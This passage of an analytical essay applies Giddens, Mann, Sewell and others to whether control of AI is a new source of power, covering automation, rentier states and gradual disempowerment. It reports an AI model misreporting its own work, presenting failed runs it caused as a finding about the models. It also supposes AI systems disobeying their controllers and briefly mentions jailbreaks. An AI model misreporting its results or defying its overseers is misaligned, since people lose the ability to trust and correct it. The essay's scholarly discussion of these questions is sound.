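Authority also depends on assembling many people who don't spend their days growing food or making goods. Marxists often explained the rise of the first administrators by a surplus of production that could feed them. Giddens thought this explained very little, because somebody has to coordinate production before a surplus is any use to a government. Early administrations also often arose where many of their subjects were badly deprived, perhaps because officials had taken the "surplus" from them. Following Weber, he added that officials can live entirely on salaries only in a developed money economy.

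Sanctions, above all military force, also add to authority. Giddens measured rule by its scope, which is how much of people's activity it reaches, and its intensity, which is how severe the penalties are. Many traditional kings ruled with great intensity but little scope, much as Mann's absolute monarchs had despotic power without much infrastructural power. A modern employer can't use force but directs most of what staff do during working hours.

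The last item is ideology. Giddens thought that in traditional states shared beliefs mattered mainly among the elite, and schooling for a literate few encouraged them. Temples and palaces that dominated a city probably impressed everyone else.

Giddens called a place that concentrates both kinds of resource a "power container". Castles and cities were once the main ones, and modern examples include firms, hospitals and, above all, nation-states. A data center on its own seems to fit the definition only in part, since it holds a vast amount of equipment but very few people. The company that runs it fits fully because it also has staff and records.

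### Meaning, power and sanctions

Giddens also used the two kinds of resource to classify institutions. He held that whenever people interact, they communicate meaning, use resources and apply sanctions, which range from a raised eyebrow to a prison term. He called the corresponding features of a society signification, domination and legitimation. Wikipedia's *Structuration Theory* explains them as meaning, power and norms. Every institution has all three, and its type depends on which comes first. The first two columns of this table paraphrase Giddens, and the AI examples are inferences from his definitions.

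| Type of institution | What comes first | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic orders | Meaning | A chatbot explains to millions of people what counts as a fair tax |
| Political institutions | Power over people | Managers at an AI company assign engineers to a new model |
| Economic institutions | Power over things | SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic |
| Law | Sanctions | An export control forbids a company to serve foreigners |

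Giddens uses "political" unusually broadly, to describe any organization's ability to marshal authoritative resources, so a company has a political side whenever a manager directs staff. Mann kept the word for states. Giddens would therefore call the power that Anthropic's managers have over its engineers political, while Mann would call it economic.

The table has no row for armies, because Giddens counted violence among the sanctions. He defined a state as a political organization that rules a territory and can use violence to sustain that rule. If a government builds autonomous weapons, the weapons are allocative resources, and they give the government's authority a more intense sanction.

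### Chips, records and refusals

Chips are physical artifacts, and electricity is a natural force that people have harnessed. Both are clearly allocative.

Weights are harder to classify. They exist only as marks on a physical storage device, which makes them a material product. But they are also stored information, derived largely from what people have written, and Giddens made stored information the foundation of authoritative resources. How people use the information seems to settle the question. Giddens had in mind records of particular people, which officials consult in order to manage them. A company doesn't use weights to look people up but runs them to get work done, much as a mill owner runs a loom, so they belong with technology as an allocative resource.

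A company's records of what its users ask an AI are coded information about individuals. Anyone who manages those individuals could use a log that shows who asked about strikes or about a medical condition. AI also makes large archives more useful, because their use was once limited by how many clerks were free to read the files. A model can read every message that 5,000 employees send and give a manager the names of the ten who seem most likely to quit. The manager would then be supervising people through stored information alone, which joins Giddens's two senses of surveillance. This would extend the scope of the employer's rule without making its penalties more severe.

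The right to decide who uses a model can rest on either kind of resource. A company that turns away a customer is withholding a product, which is an allocative resource. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, it relied on its authority to direct people and didn't need to own any chips. That authority overrode the company's control of its product, which is some support for Giddens's refusal to rank the two kinds of resource.

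The ability to shape a model's behavior involves both allocative and authoritative resources. Managers direct engineers, who alter the weights, and the altered model may then affect what users do. Giddens thought that power includes influence over which options people consider at all, which political scientists call "non-decision-making". If an insurer's chatbot never mentions that customers can appeal, fewer will appeal, although nobody has forbidden it. Such a chatbot is a thing, but it is also a means of dominion over human activities, so whoever shapes its behavior has an authoritative resource by Giddens's 1985 definition.

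Users don't always go along with this. According to Wikipedia, Gerardine DeSanctis and Marshall Scott Poole adapted Giddens's theory in 1994 to software that helps groups make decisions, and distinguished faithful from unfaithful uses of a technology. A jailbreak is an unfaithful use in this sense.

### A hundred clerks

Suppose an insurance company employs 100 clerks to settle claims, then replaces them with AI agents that settle as many claims equally well. Before the change, the company needed everything on Giddens's list. It assembled the clerks in one building, kept figures on their output, paid supervisors to watch them, could dismiss anyone who refused to work, and tried to make them proud of the firm. Afterward it needs chips, electricity, a license to use a model and a few engineers. It still keeps logs, but they record what programs have done, and it no longer has clerks to discipline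 or motivate. The company now spends money on things to get the work it used to get by directing people.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe such a change on the scale of nations. They argue that a state's influence historically rested on its wealth and population. A collection of highly capable AI agents would rival a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor". Power would then depend on how capable a country's AI systems were and how many chips it had to run them.

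In one sense, employers have always turned capital into labor by paying wages. The agents remove the step in which a person accepts a job and a manager gets her to do it, which is where a company needs authoritative resources. Hendrycks and colleagues forecast this change but don't measure how far it has gone, which would depend heavily on how much checking the agents need. If the insurer had to hire 60 people to review the agents' decisions, most of its capital would still go to paying clerks.

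The simplest way to classify the agents is as an allocative resource, because the insurer commands no person by running them. When telephone companies replaced human operators with automatic switches, they had more equipment and fewer subordinates, and the switches didn't require a new category of resource. On this reading, control of AI is a familiar source of power, like owning a steel mill.

The allocative reading is compatible with AI systems being agents. Giddens wrote in 1985 that "not all agents are human beings", which leaves open the possibility that an AI system could be one. But his definition of authoritative resources refers to the activities of human beings, so command over any other sort of agent would fall outside it. He also held that to be a human being is to have reasons for what one does and to be able to discuss them if asked. A chatbot readily gives reasons, but it is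 often hard to tell whether they are the ones that produced its answer.

The word "human" in Giddens's definition of authoritative resources is useful, and counting control of AI agents as authoritative would mean dropping it. The case for doing so is that a definition should follow function. The insurer's agents divide up the cases, pass files to one another and check one another's decisions, which is what an administration does. If authoritative resources are really about coordination, the insurer has as much of it as before and lacks only the people. Control of AI would then be a new form of a known source of power, a kind of authority without subordinates. But without the word "human", the definition could also cover animals. A farmer coordinates a team of oxen, and a shepherd's dog obeys commands, yet Giddens would presumably have classed both animals under domination over nature.

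AI fits Giddens's definition of an authoritative resource much better when we consider the policyholders. They are people, and the insurer still decides which documents they must send, how long they wait and whether they can afford to fix the roof before winter. It also still has files on all of them. If the agents can go through a customer's entire history for every claim, which 100 clerks never had time to do, the insurer has gained authority over its customers even though it no longer has clerks to command.

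The most radical reading is that Giddens's division no longer holds. His two kinds of resource were worth separating partly because people acquired them so differently. A rich merchant could buy a shipload of grain in an afternoon but might need years to build a competent and loyal staff. If buying chips now has the same effect as recruiting and training a staff, the two kinds begin to look like one, and anyone who counts them separately will overlook what the owner of the chips can do. Control of AI would then be a new source of power, since neither heading would describe it properly.

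This conclusion seems premature. Giddens thought that how far a society concentrates its allocative resources depends mainly on its authoritative ones, and he wanted social scientists to study how the relations between the two vary. If it becomes easier to substitute things for people, one of those relations has changed, but a manager can still tell which of her resources are people. The difference matters to her because clerks can strike or resign, which is an instance of what Giddens called the dialectic of control. He was willing to add categories when he thought the existing ones hid something, as when he separated industrialism from capitalism. The view that the distinction breaks down would be more convincing if the insurer could also do without its managers and engineers, so that hardly anyone in the company gave or took orders.

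For now, the insurer's AI agents are best classified as both allocative resources that replaced people and means of authority over the policyholders. This makes them unlike a loom, which only replaces people, or a filing cabinet, which is only a means of authority. In Giddens's scheme, as in Mann's, control of AI therefore comes closest to being a means of strengthening several known sources of power at once.

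### Would "human" and "nonhuman" work better?

The historian William Sewell admired Giddens's theory but thought its concept of a resource was too vague. In *A Theory of Structure*, Sewell (1992) paraphrased one of Giddens's definitions in ordinary English as "anything that can serve as a source of power in social interactions", and complained that it contained nothing new. He proposed dividing resources into human and nonhuman ones. Nonhuman resources are objects, living or lifeless, natural or manufactured, that people can use to gain or keep power. Human resources are physical strength, dexterity, knowledge and emotional commitments that serve the same purpose.

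Giddens's authoritative resources give someone command over other people. Sewell's human resources include people's own qualities, such as knowledge, so a clerk who remembers every exclusion in a flood policy has a resource even if nobody reports to her. Sewell insisted that everyone controls some human and some nonhuman resources, however poor or oppressed they are. In the insurance case, Giddens's terms mainly describe the change in the company's power, while Sewell's also describe what happened to the clerks, whose knowledge of claims is no longer worth much to an employer.

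In Sewell's terms, the agents are nonhuman resources because they are manufactured objects. The category also includes living things such as oxen. This classification does not depend on whether settling claims without clerks counts as coordinating an activity.

Sewell also better explained why things are valuable. He replaced Giddens's "rules" with "schemas", general procedures and assumptions that people can carry from one situation to another, and argued that objects become resources only through the schemas that govern their use. Among the Kwakiutl, an Indigenous people of the Pacific Northwest, chiefs gave away large numbers of Hudson Bay blankets at ceremonies called potlatches. The gifts brought them prestige, marriage alliances and military support. Without the potlatch, the same blankets would only have kept people warm. Similarly, a factory yields different resources to different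 people depending on whether a capitalist or a workers' cooperative owns it.

The same is true of the insurer's agents. If the 100 clerks had owned the company, they could have bought the agents themselves and shared the savings. If the law required a licensed adjuster to sign every refusal, the agents would still be useful, but the company would need adjusters and its capital would have bought much less labor. Hendrycks and colleagues measure power by chips and capability, which leaves out the rules that determine how much power a given number of chips can bring and who gets it.

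People can also learn schemas from objects. Sewell pointed out that workers learn the rules of wage labor from a factory's gate, time clock and assembly line. Customers likewise learn that a company expects them to cheat when its claims chatbot asks for a receipt before it asks what happened. A developer that controls a widely used model can therefore influence the assumptions of many people at once. Giddens's two kinds of resource describe this influence less well, because it may not involve directing anyone to do anything in particular.

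But people don't always learn the intended lesson. Sewell noted that, for Marx, workers could also learn from a factory that production is collective, which undermines the idea of private property. Similarly, a manager may conclude from the insurer's agents that clerks were always replaceable, while a clerk may conclude that the agents were built on writing by people like her and that she deserves a share of the income from them.

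Sewell's revision has more difficulty with knowledge. He counted novels, statute books and contracts as resources because they embody schemas in physical form. But a lawyer has to apply the statute book to cases its drafters never imagined, and Sewell classed knowledge like hers as a human resource. He held that the real test of knowing a rule is the ability to apply it in unfamiliar cases. An AI agent that correctly settles a kind of claim it has not handled before passes that test, although it is an object and not a human.

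Sewell could answer that agency also involves desires and intentions, and that he attributed these to humans. This may be a good reason to deny that the insurer's software is an agent in his sense, but it doesn't show that the software lacks knowledge by his test. His scheme can still include the software as a nonhuman resource that serves the same function as human knowledge. That makes control of AI a new form of a known source of power, which is a slightly stronger claim than the allocative reading of Giddens supports.

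Emotional commitments are harder to replace. Sewell argued that a king's power comes from the fear and reverence his actual subjects feel for him, not from the abstract idea of majesty. An AI company's power depends partly on whether people trust its models, and that trust exists only in the people. Two insurers with identical chips and AI agents could have very different amounts of power over their customers if one insurer's customers accepted its decisions and the other's took every refusal to court.

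## Would control of AI free rulers from needing other people's compliance?

An insurer with 100 clerks has to keep them reasonably willing to work, unless it replaces them with AI agents. Giddens thought that everyone who has power over other people depends in some way on their compliance. If AI could free a whole government from that dependence, this would be the best argument for calling control of AI a new source of power.

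### Why the weak can push back

In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens (1984) defined control as the ability of some people to influence the circumstances in which others act. A year later, he argued that subordinates respond to any strategy of control by their superiors with strategies of their own, which he called the dialectic of control. They can respond because power over them presumes their "active compliance". A manager can order a worker to pack 300 boxes a shift, but the worker decides how carefully to pack them and whether to mention that the labels are wrong.

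Prisons are a hard test of the idea that rulers need other people's compliance, because the staff have locks and weapons and control the inmates' whole day. Yet Giddens noted that studies of prisons and asylums are full of "effort-bargains", deals that the staff have to make with inmates to keep the place running. A guard might overlook some smuggled tobacco as long as the cell block stays quiet. He even thought that a system that depends on controlling much of people's lives is likely to be less stable, presumably because it gives them more chances to refuse.

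He also had some sympathy for powerful people who complain that they can't get much done. A corporation may have enormous resources, but its chief executive can use them only as far as her staff go along with her.

Giddens wrote that the dialectic of control "always operates" in power struggles, but that subordinates differ greatly in how much they can do with their resources. For example, a slave who works slowly has some power but remains enslaved.

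The claim also assumes that the superior wants something from the subordinate. A ruler who only wants a people's land, and can drive them off it, doesn't need to bargain with them. In the past, though, he needed soldiers to drive them off, and Weber thought he would normally need an administrative staff as well. Rulers have thus depended on compliance from their subjects and from their soldiers and staff, and AI might reduce both kinds of dependence.

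### The argument for a new source

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people take deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting, but more because these systems have always needed human work and thought. The paper suggests that we easily overlook this need because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

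Labor has received around 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she has the money because she also does something that others will pay for. Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them.

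States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for skilled workers and motivated armies pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff his security forces, and they may refuse his orders.

AI could replace people in all these roles. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. A sufficiently general AI might do those tasks too. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed this up, because a firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. AI officials would also appeal to rulers because, "if successfully controlled", they would not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds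 of conscience.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) explain how control of AI could change a ruler's motives. They think that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. They compare AI to oil. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives mostly on income from a natural resource instead of taxing its citizens' work. Such a government gains little from educating its people, and many of these countries stay poor despite their resource wealth, a pattern known as the resource curse.

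Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to drill, keep records and carry guns, whereas AI and robots might do all of these jobs. Oil also runs out. Drago and Laine doubt the common argument that some jobs are safe because people will always want a human to do them. Most parents want a human teacher for their children, but Drago and Laine argue that this won't matter much if the government has no reason to pay for schools and the parents have no income.

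They also point out that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. An investor may not recognize a brilliant researcher, and the researcher may turn him down because she cares more about her own project. With advanced AI, anyone with enough chips could run a copy of an AI that is equally good at research and has no project of its own. A rich person would then depend much less on whether talented people wanted to work for him.

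Together, these steps describe a ruler who could have goods made, orders carried out and enemies defeated without other people's cooperation. His subjects could withhold nothing he needed, so the dialectic of control would stop operating, which Giddens thought could not happen. The conclusion that this would be a new source of power is an inference from Giddens's theory, since neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Drago and Laine set out to classify power.

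The ruler's subjects would still feel the effects of his machines through goods, beliefs or force, all of which are familiar. But Mann distinguished sources of power by how they organize people to reach goals, and this ruler would reach his goals while organizing hardly anyone.

### What oil states show

The comparison with oil only partly supports the argument. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the men who would rule them for decades came to power. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

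Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how rulers judge the threats to their survival. If they are right, a ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes may still look after them because he is afraid of them. Norway, by contrast, avoided the resource curse because it had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, so its citizens could insist on a share.

These cases suggest that people do not become powerless just because they lose economic importance. The intelligence curse would make them powerless only if it also removed Drago and Laine's second reason, people's ability to threaten the ruler or vote him out. The argument therefore depends more on automating soldiers and police than on automating clerks.

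### Whom would the ruler still need?

Giddens's theory suggests that a ruler who no longer needs clerks will need other people instead. People make the chips that AI runs on, repair the servers and keep the power on. Hale (2026), in *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*, reports that employers had been advertising half of the open positions for over a month. The supply of chips constrains some governments even more. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. Trade data also suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, and a government that has to rely on smugglers still needs other people's compliance.

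But workers can be needed and still have little leverage. AI developers also depend on data workers, who rate models' answers and label the data that models learn from. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a technology workers' union and an advocacy group, describes low wages, unpaid training time and little control over the work among data workers in the United States. A data worker who quits is probably easier to replace than an engineer who understands how a chip factory runs.

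A ruler would probably depend on fewer people, as in an automated ministry, and those people would be harder to replace. A thousand engineers could also act together more easily than a million clerks. This would preserve the dialectic of control for the engineers. Everyone else would benefit only if the engineers cared what happened to them, as soldiers sometimes do when they recognize their neighbors in a crowd.

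Companies also depend on customers. A developer that put all its customers out of work would have nobody to sell to, unless other companies bought everything it made. Drago and Laine think this is possible in an economy where the owners of land, energy, data centers and robots trade mainly with one another. A ruler who owned automated mines, factories and power stations wouldn't need to sell anything. For now, AI companies need customers as much as any other business does.

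Rival holders of AI might also constrain one another. A ruler who could do without workers would still have to worry about other governments and companies with their own AI. He might need their chips, and he would need them not to attack him. Bargaining between such rivals would be an exercise of ordinary economic and military power.

It is less clear whether this rivalry would protect anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the economy, culture and the state could restrain one another. They reply that influence among the three can just as easily do harm, as when tobacco companies used their profits to sway both governments and public opinion. Fixing a problem in one can also create a weakness in another. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the state for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes.

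The claim that control of AI would free rulers from needing other people's compliance is convincing about ordinary people but less so about rival rulers. Medieval barons often restrained kings, though peasants gained little from it. Similarly, several competing holders of AI could prevent any one of them from becoming all-powerful and still have no reason to consult the public.

Some rulers also want things that only people can give. Giddens quotes a remark from Hegel's account of a master and a slave, that self-consciousness finds satisfaction "only in another self-consciousness". A master who wants the slave's respect can't get it from a machine. A dictator who wants admiration would therefore still need other people, who could refuse to show it. This is a weak safeguard, since frightened people can feign admiration convincingly and a ruler may care more about safety than admiration.

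### What if the machines don't comply?

The argument assumes that AI systems will do what the person who controls them wants. Giddens thought that being an agent means having power, and he left room for agents that are not human. If AI systems are agents in his sense, a ruler who replaced human staff with them would still have subordinates with some power to influence him, and what Giddens called the dialectic of control would continue.

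It isn't obvious that AI systems are subordinates in Giddens's sense. He described an agent as something able to make a difference to the world, but that description also fits a flood, which can't bargain. In his example, inmates adjust their behavior to how the staff treat them in order to get better terms. An AI system that did the same would be a subordinate with a strategy, but one that merely misread its instructions would be a faulty machine, however much damage it did.

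AI developers don't treat their models' compliance as certain. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in 2026, OpenAI says the model matches human intentions better than any other it has made. OpenAI also says that Astra is markedly better at understanding what users want and at restraining its own behavior, and that it tested this with a new evaluation modeled on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI is describing its own product, but its claims imply that earlier models complied less well. It also would not need to test for compliance if it could take it for granted.

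Drago and Laine expect that a future AI army would be easier to control than a human one, because its commanders could write permissions into code. They also expect control to be more centralized, since fewer people would have to agree before the army acted. They aren't sure whether these changes would make coups easier or harder. A rival who obtained the right codes would control the whole army at once, whereas a rival general today has to win over thousands of soldiers.

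Kulveit and colleagues are more doubtful that anyone would stay in charge. They describe a state in which politicians nominally decide but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is. Oversight might then require more AI, because the work would be too fast and complicated for people to follow. The ruler would then depend on systems he couldn't check instead of on his officials, and control of AI could hardly be a new source of power for him because he wouldn't really have it.

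AI systems that disobeyed a ruler would not necessarily help the ruler's subjects. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd because he has family in it. An AI system might refuse because its developer trained it to, or for a reason nobody understood, and it could just as well refuse an order to stop firing.

### How far replacement has gone

Epoch AI has tested whether AI could replace its own employees. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tested AI on tasks from his job, and it failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger test in October, in which researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one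 attempt at each task and no human help.

The graders in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models against lists of requirements based on the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. A score of 100 percent would mean that a model met every requirement and Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, so this doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to replacing anyone. For example, models could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. When asked to run a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

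In November, Epoch published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Work that falls short of the standard can still be useful, although someone has to find and fix each mistake. The October test also understates what AI can do at Epoch, because the researchers removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. A test that drops each task once AI masters it will always seem to show that people are still necessary. Epoch now partly automates basic charting, and Hong and colleagues expect staff to hand over more tasks as models reach the required standard.

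Epoch's tasks come from a single research organization, and people do all of them at a computer. Models do better when success is precisely defined. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped solve problems that had been open for years. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs. A ruler needs a great deal of this kind of work, from policing a riot to repairing a power line.

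AI developers also still need researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training technique as useful as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The test covers only one technique, and AI can speed up research a lot without inventing new methods. But a ruler who wanted to stay ahead of his rivals would still have to keep human researchers on his side.

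### What would have to be automated

Automating office work alone would not free a ruler from needing other people's compliance. A ruler who no longer needed workers but still needed soldiers would be in roughly the position of an oil-rich autocrat, who has to worry about his own guards' loyalty. If he needed workers but not soldiers, he could force people to work, but he would still need some effort and care from them and would probably end up making deals with them, as prison staff do with prisoners.

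He would have to automate both, and the work the AI depends on. That means making chips, generating electricity, repairing equipment and improving the models. Much of this work is physical, so robots would have to do it. AI would have to supervise other AI reliably enough that the ruler didn't need engineers to tell him whether it was obeying. He would also need to have no serious rivals, or be strong enough to ignore them.

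No government or company is close to meeting these conditions, but ordinary people could lose much of their leverage before all of them are met. A small group whose members still depended on a few thousand engineers and on one another's chips could do without the compliance of nearly everyone else. Its power would still rest on wealth, office and arms, but strikes, tax revolts and mass desertion would no longer do much to limit it.

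## Why do the schemes count differently, and how has a new category been justified before?

A ruler who no longer needed most people would still rely on wealth, office and arms. Mann would count these as three kinds of power. Runciman would count two, because he would class office and arms together as coercive power. They count differently because they are sorting different things, not because they disagree about any fact, and the same may be true of people who disagree about AI.

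### Four rules and one company

Around 1800, the British East India Company traded in tea and cloth, collected taxes from millions of Indians, and kept its own large army. Theorists differ on how many kinds of power this gave it.

Runciman would look at how the Company got people to comply. It paid weavers and threatened taxpayers, so it had at least economic and coercive power. Giddens would look at what it commanded. He would also find two kinds of resource, but his would be things, such as muskets, and people, such as the soldiers who carried them. Mann would look at how it organized people, and would find a trading network, an army and a territorial administration, which makes three. Weber's class, status and party sort groups, so they don't give a count. The shareholders shared a class situation, and the Company's friends in Parliament acted as a party.

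| Theorist | What he sorts | Kinds | What would add another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | Groups among whom power is distributed | 3 | Another basis on which people share life chances or band together |
| Runciman | Means of getting people to comply | 3 | Almost nothing, since goods, beliefs and force cover nearly every means |
| Giddens | What someone commands | 2 | Something that is neither a thing nor a person |
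| Mann | Ways of organizing people | 4 | A way of organizing people that the other four don't provide |

When one person calls control of AI a new kind of power and another denies it, they may disagree about AI or about the rules for counting kinds of power. We could find out which by asking each what evidence would change their mind. A follower of Mann could point to people coordinating their lives through AI outside any existing organization. A follower of Runciman would struggle to name any such evidence, so learning more about AI won't settle an argument between these two.

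Some rules may still be better than others, and how we should judge them depends partly on what the kinds are supposed to be. Schroeder reads Mann's sources as things that emerge in history, not as ideal types, the simplified models that scholars impose on a messy reality. Heiskala thinks Mann's concepts tend to be ideal types, and proposes a longer list partly because it might better suit the study of our own time. On Heiskala's reading, we may add AI to the list whenever that helps us understand events, whereas on Schroeder's we would first have to find an existing network of people.

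Mann's view seems closer to Schroeder's. In *The sources of social power revisited*, Mann (2006) says that his sources are embodied in real networks of people, in contrast to the resources that individuals hold in the scheme of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Chips and model weights are resources of that sort, so listing what an AI company owns would not persuade Mann to add a fifth source.

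### Should armies have a category of their own?

Mann added a kind of power to the existing list by splitting political power in two. Schroeder notes that Marx, Weber, Durkheim and most later theorists worked with economic, ideological and political power.

The older view has a good reason for grouping armies with governments. According to Giddens, Weber defined political organizations by their use of force because he couldn't define them by their goals, which have ranged from feeding people to patronizing art. But Weber admitted that households and kinship groups have used force too. Mann instead tied political power to the central regulation of a territory, so he needed a separate category for organized violence.

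Mann also had historical evidence that political and military control have often diverged. Heiskala (2015) cites his examples of the Roman Empire and postwar Western Europe and Japan. Japan's elected governments, for instance, made its laws and collected its taxes but relied heavily on American forces for defense.

Splitting the category also helps to explain the nineteenth century. In Mann's account, as Schroeder summarizes it, war took its largest share of Western societies' money and manpower at the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Over the following decades, states shrank relative to the rest of society but took on many new functions. Using two categories, a historian can say that armies took a smaller share of resources while governments reached further into daily life, rather than having to say that political power both shrank and grew.

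The Italian sociologist Gianfranco Poggi defended the older list in a chapter of *An Anatomy of Power* (2006). He bases his reasoning on three human vulnerabilities in a passage from *Forms of Power* (2001), which Wordtrade's *Social Power* reproduces. People struggle to find meaning in the world, they can't be sure of getting what they need to survive, and their bodies are fragile. A group has power if it can relieve or worsen people's anxiety about one of these, depending on how others behave. Poggi therefore counts three kinds of power: ideological, economic and political. Armies and courts both fall under political power because both can threaten people's bodies.

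Malesevic (2006), in *Violence, power and Nation-States*, quotes Poggi on his "own bloody-minded identification of politics with violence". For Poggi, a command is political if the person who gives it could ultimately use force against anyone who disobeys. A tax bill fits this definition because the police can eventually use force against someone who keeps refusing to pay.

Classifications that start from human psychology can arrive at either three or four kinds of power. *Power and Leadership* derives Mann's four from people's motives by separating the wish to belong from the wish to avoid harm. Poggi's total of three depends on treating the fear that makes people pay taxes and the fear of an invading army as the same.

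The last chapter of Poggi's *Forms of Power* is about military elites, which tend to use organized coercion for their own ends. Mann agrees that generals sometimes do this, but he concludes that they have a separate source of power, while Poggi treats their power as a special form of political power. People who agree on all the facts about AI could disagree in the same way about whether it is a new source of power or a new form of an old one.

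Runciman's scheme puts him on Poggi's side, but *The Old Question* (1987), his review of Mann's first volume, suggests a way to judge the dispute. He wrote that historical sociology must use theory and historical detail to bring each other to life, and should be judged by whether it succeeds. Mann's split does well by that test because it makes the nineteenth century easier to understand.

Mann's later attempt to define the boundary between political and military power is less convincing. In an interview quoted in *The rule of war*, a post on a geography blog, he said that political power relies on coercion that is routine, mostly non-lethal and governed by rules, while military power is lethal violence with few rules or none. *The rule of war* objects that modern armies are highly bureaucratic and that law plays a large part in how they fight. This seems right, since an air force whose lawyers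 review its targets may follow more rules than some police forces do. Autonomous weapons would make the boundary even harder to draw, because they would kill people while following written instructions more exactly than tax officials do. But the objection doesn't affect Mann's evidence that the two powers have often been held by different people.

Control of AI has not yet met the standard that military power met. The split between SpaceX, Anthropic and the Commerce Department in the summer of 2026 shows that the parts of control can be separated from one another, but it doesn't show that control of AI can exist separately from wealth and office. Evidence for that would be a person with little money, no office, no army and few followers who still got her way because she controlled a leading model. An engineer who secretly controlled an AI system might qualify, but nobody has found such an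 engineer.

Nobody has shown that a separate category for AI would explain events better. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that national power will come to depend on AI systems and chips, some countries should become more influential than their wealth, armies, governments and ideas would lead us to expect. A few clear cases would be better evidence for a fifth source of power than any argument from definitions.

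Mann has been inconsistent about how independent a source must be, so the standard for a fifth source is uncertain. In 2006 he wrote that his sources have some causal autonomy but are too closely entwined to have their own "logics of development". Ten years later he said that each source did have such a logic. The earlier standard would be easier for AI to meet.

### How industry got a place of its own

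Giddens gave a technology its own category without adding a kind of power. In 1985 he listed four "institutional clusterings" of the modern world: capitalism, industrialism, surveillance, and centralized control of the means of violence. He wrote that none wholly reduces to any other.

Mann also lists four items, but his four differ from Giddens's. Giddens has no heading for ideology, and Mann's economic power covers both capitalism and industrialism, which Giddens lists separately. Both separate violence from administration, which Giddens thought depends on surveillance. This gives Mann's split some support from Giddens, who was classifying something else.

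Giddens separated industrialism from capitalism in response to an old argument about what had made the modern world. Marxists held that capitalism had, while their opponents thought that industry had, and that capitalism and socialism were minor variations of industrial society. In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens (1990) argued that each side treated one of the two as a subtype of the other. He defined capitalism as a relationship in which private owners of capital hire workers without property and produce goods for competitive markets, and industrialism as a way of making things in which machines and inanimate sources of power are central.

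Capitalism and industry also have different histories. Capitalism came first and did much to bring industry about, so it can exist without industry. The Soviet Union later had industry without private capital. Industry has also had its own effects, making possible the total wars of the twentieth century and putting most people in rich countries into what Giddens called a "created environment", which is physical but no longer simply natural.

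Giddens accepted that industrialism developed under the stimulus of capitalism but still classified it separately. This helps the case for AI in one respect, since by the same reasoning AI could be a separate category even though capitalist firms developed the leading models.

But AI would also have to be distinct from industrialism, which is harder to show. Giddens defined a machine as an artifact that uses inanimate power to accomplish "set tasks". He expressly included in industrialism workplaces where electricity is the only source of power and electronic microcircuits are the only machinery, which fairly describes a data center. Industrialism, surveillance and military power already cover most of what organizations do with AI.

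The best reply is that AI agents aren't limited to "set tasks". A loom does what its builder designed it to do, whereas a user can give an AI agent a goal and let it work out the tasks. Giddens also thought that industrialism requires people to organize production by coordinating human activity, machines and materials. If AI systems took over most of that organizing, which hasn't happened in any economy as of 2026, production would still use industrial equipment but might not be industrialism in his full sense.

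Even a fifth cluster in Giddens's scheme would not be a new kind of power. His clusters describe modern institutions, not the resources people command, so he kept his two kinds of resource when he gave industrialism its own heading. Someone could therefore hold both that AI deserves its own chapter in a history of the twenty-first century and that owning AI is an ordinary case of command over things.

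Mann does not include industry among his sources of power, and Schroeder thinks this leaves a gap. If the industrial revolutions were as important as Mann says, much of the explanation has to come from science and technology, which are not among his sources either. A historian who used Mann's four sources to explain an economy transformed by AI would have the same difficulty.

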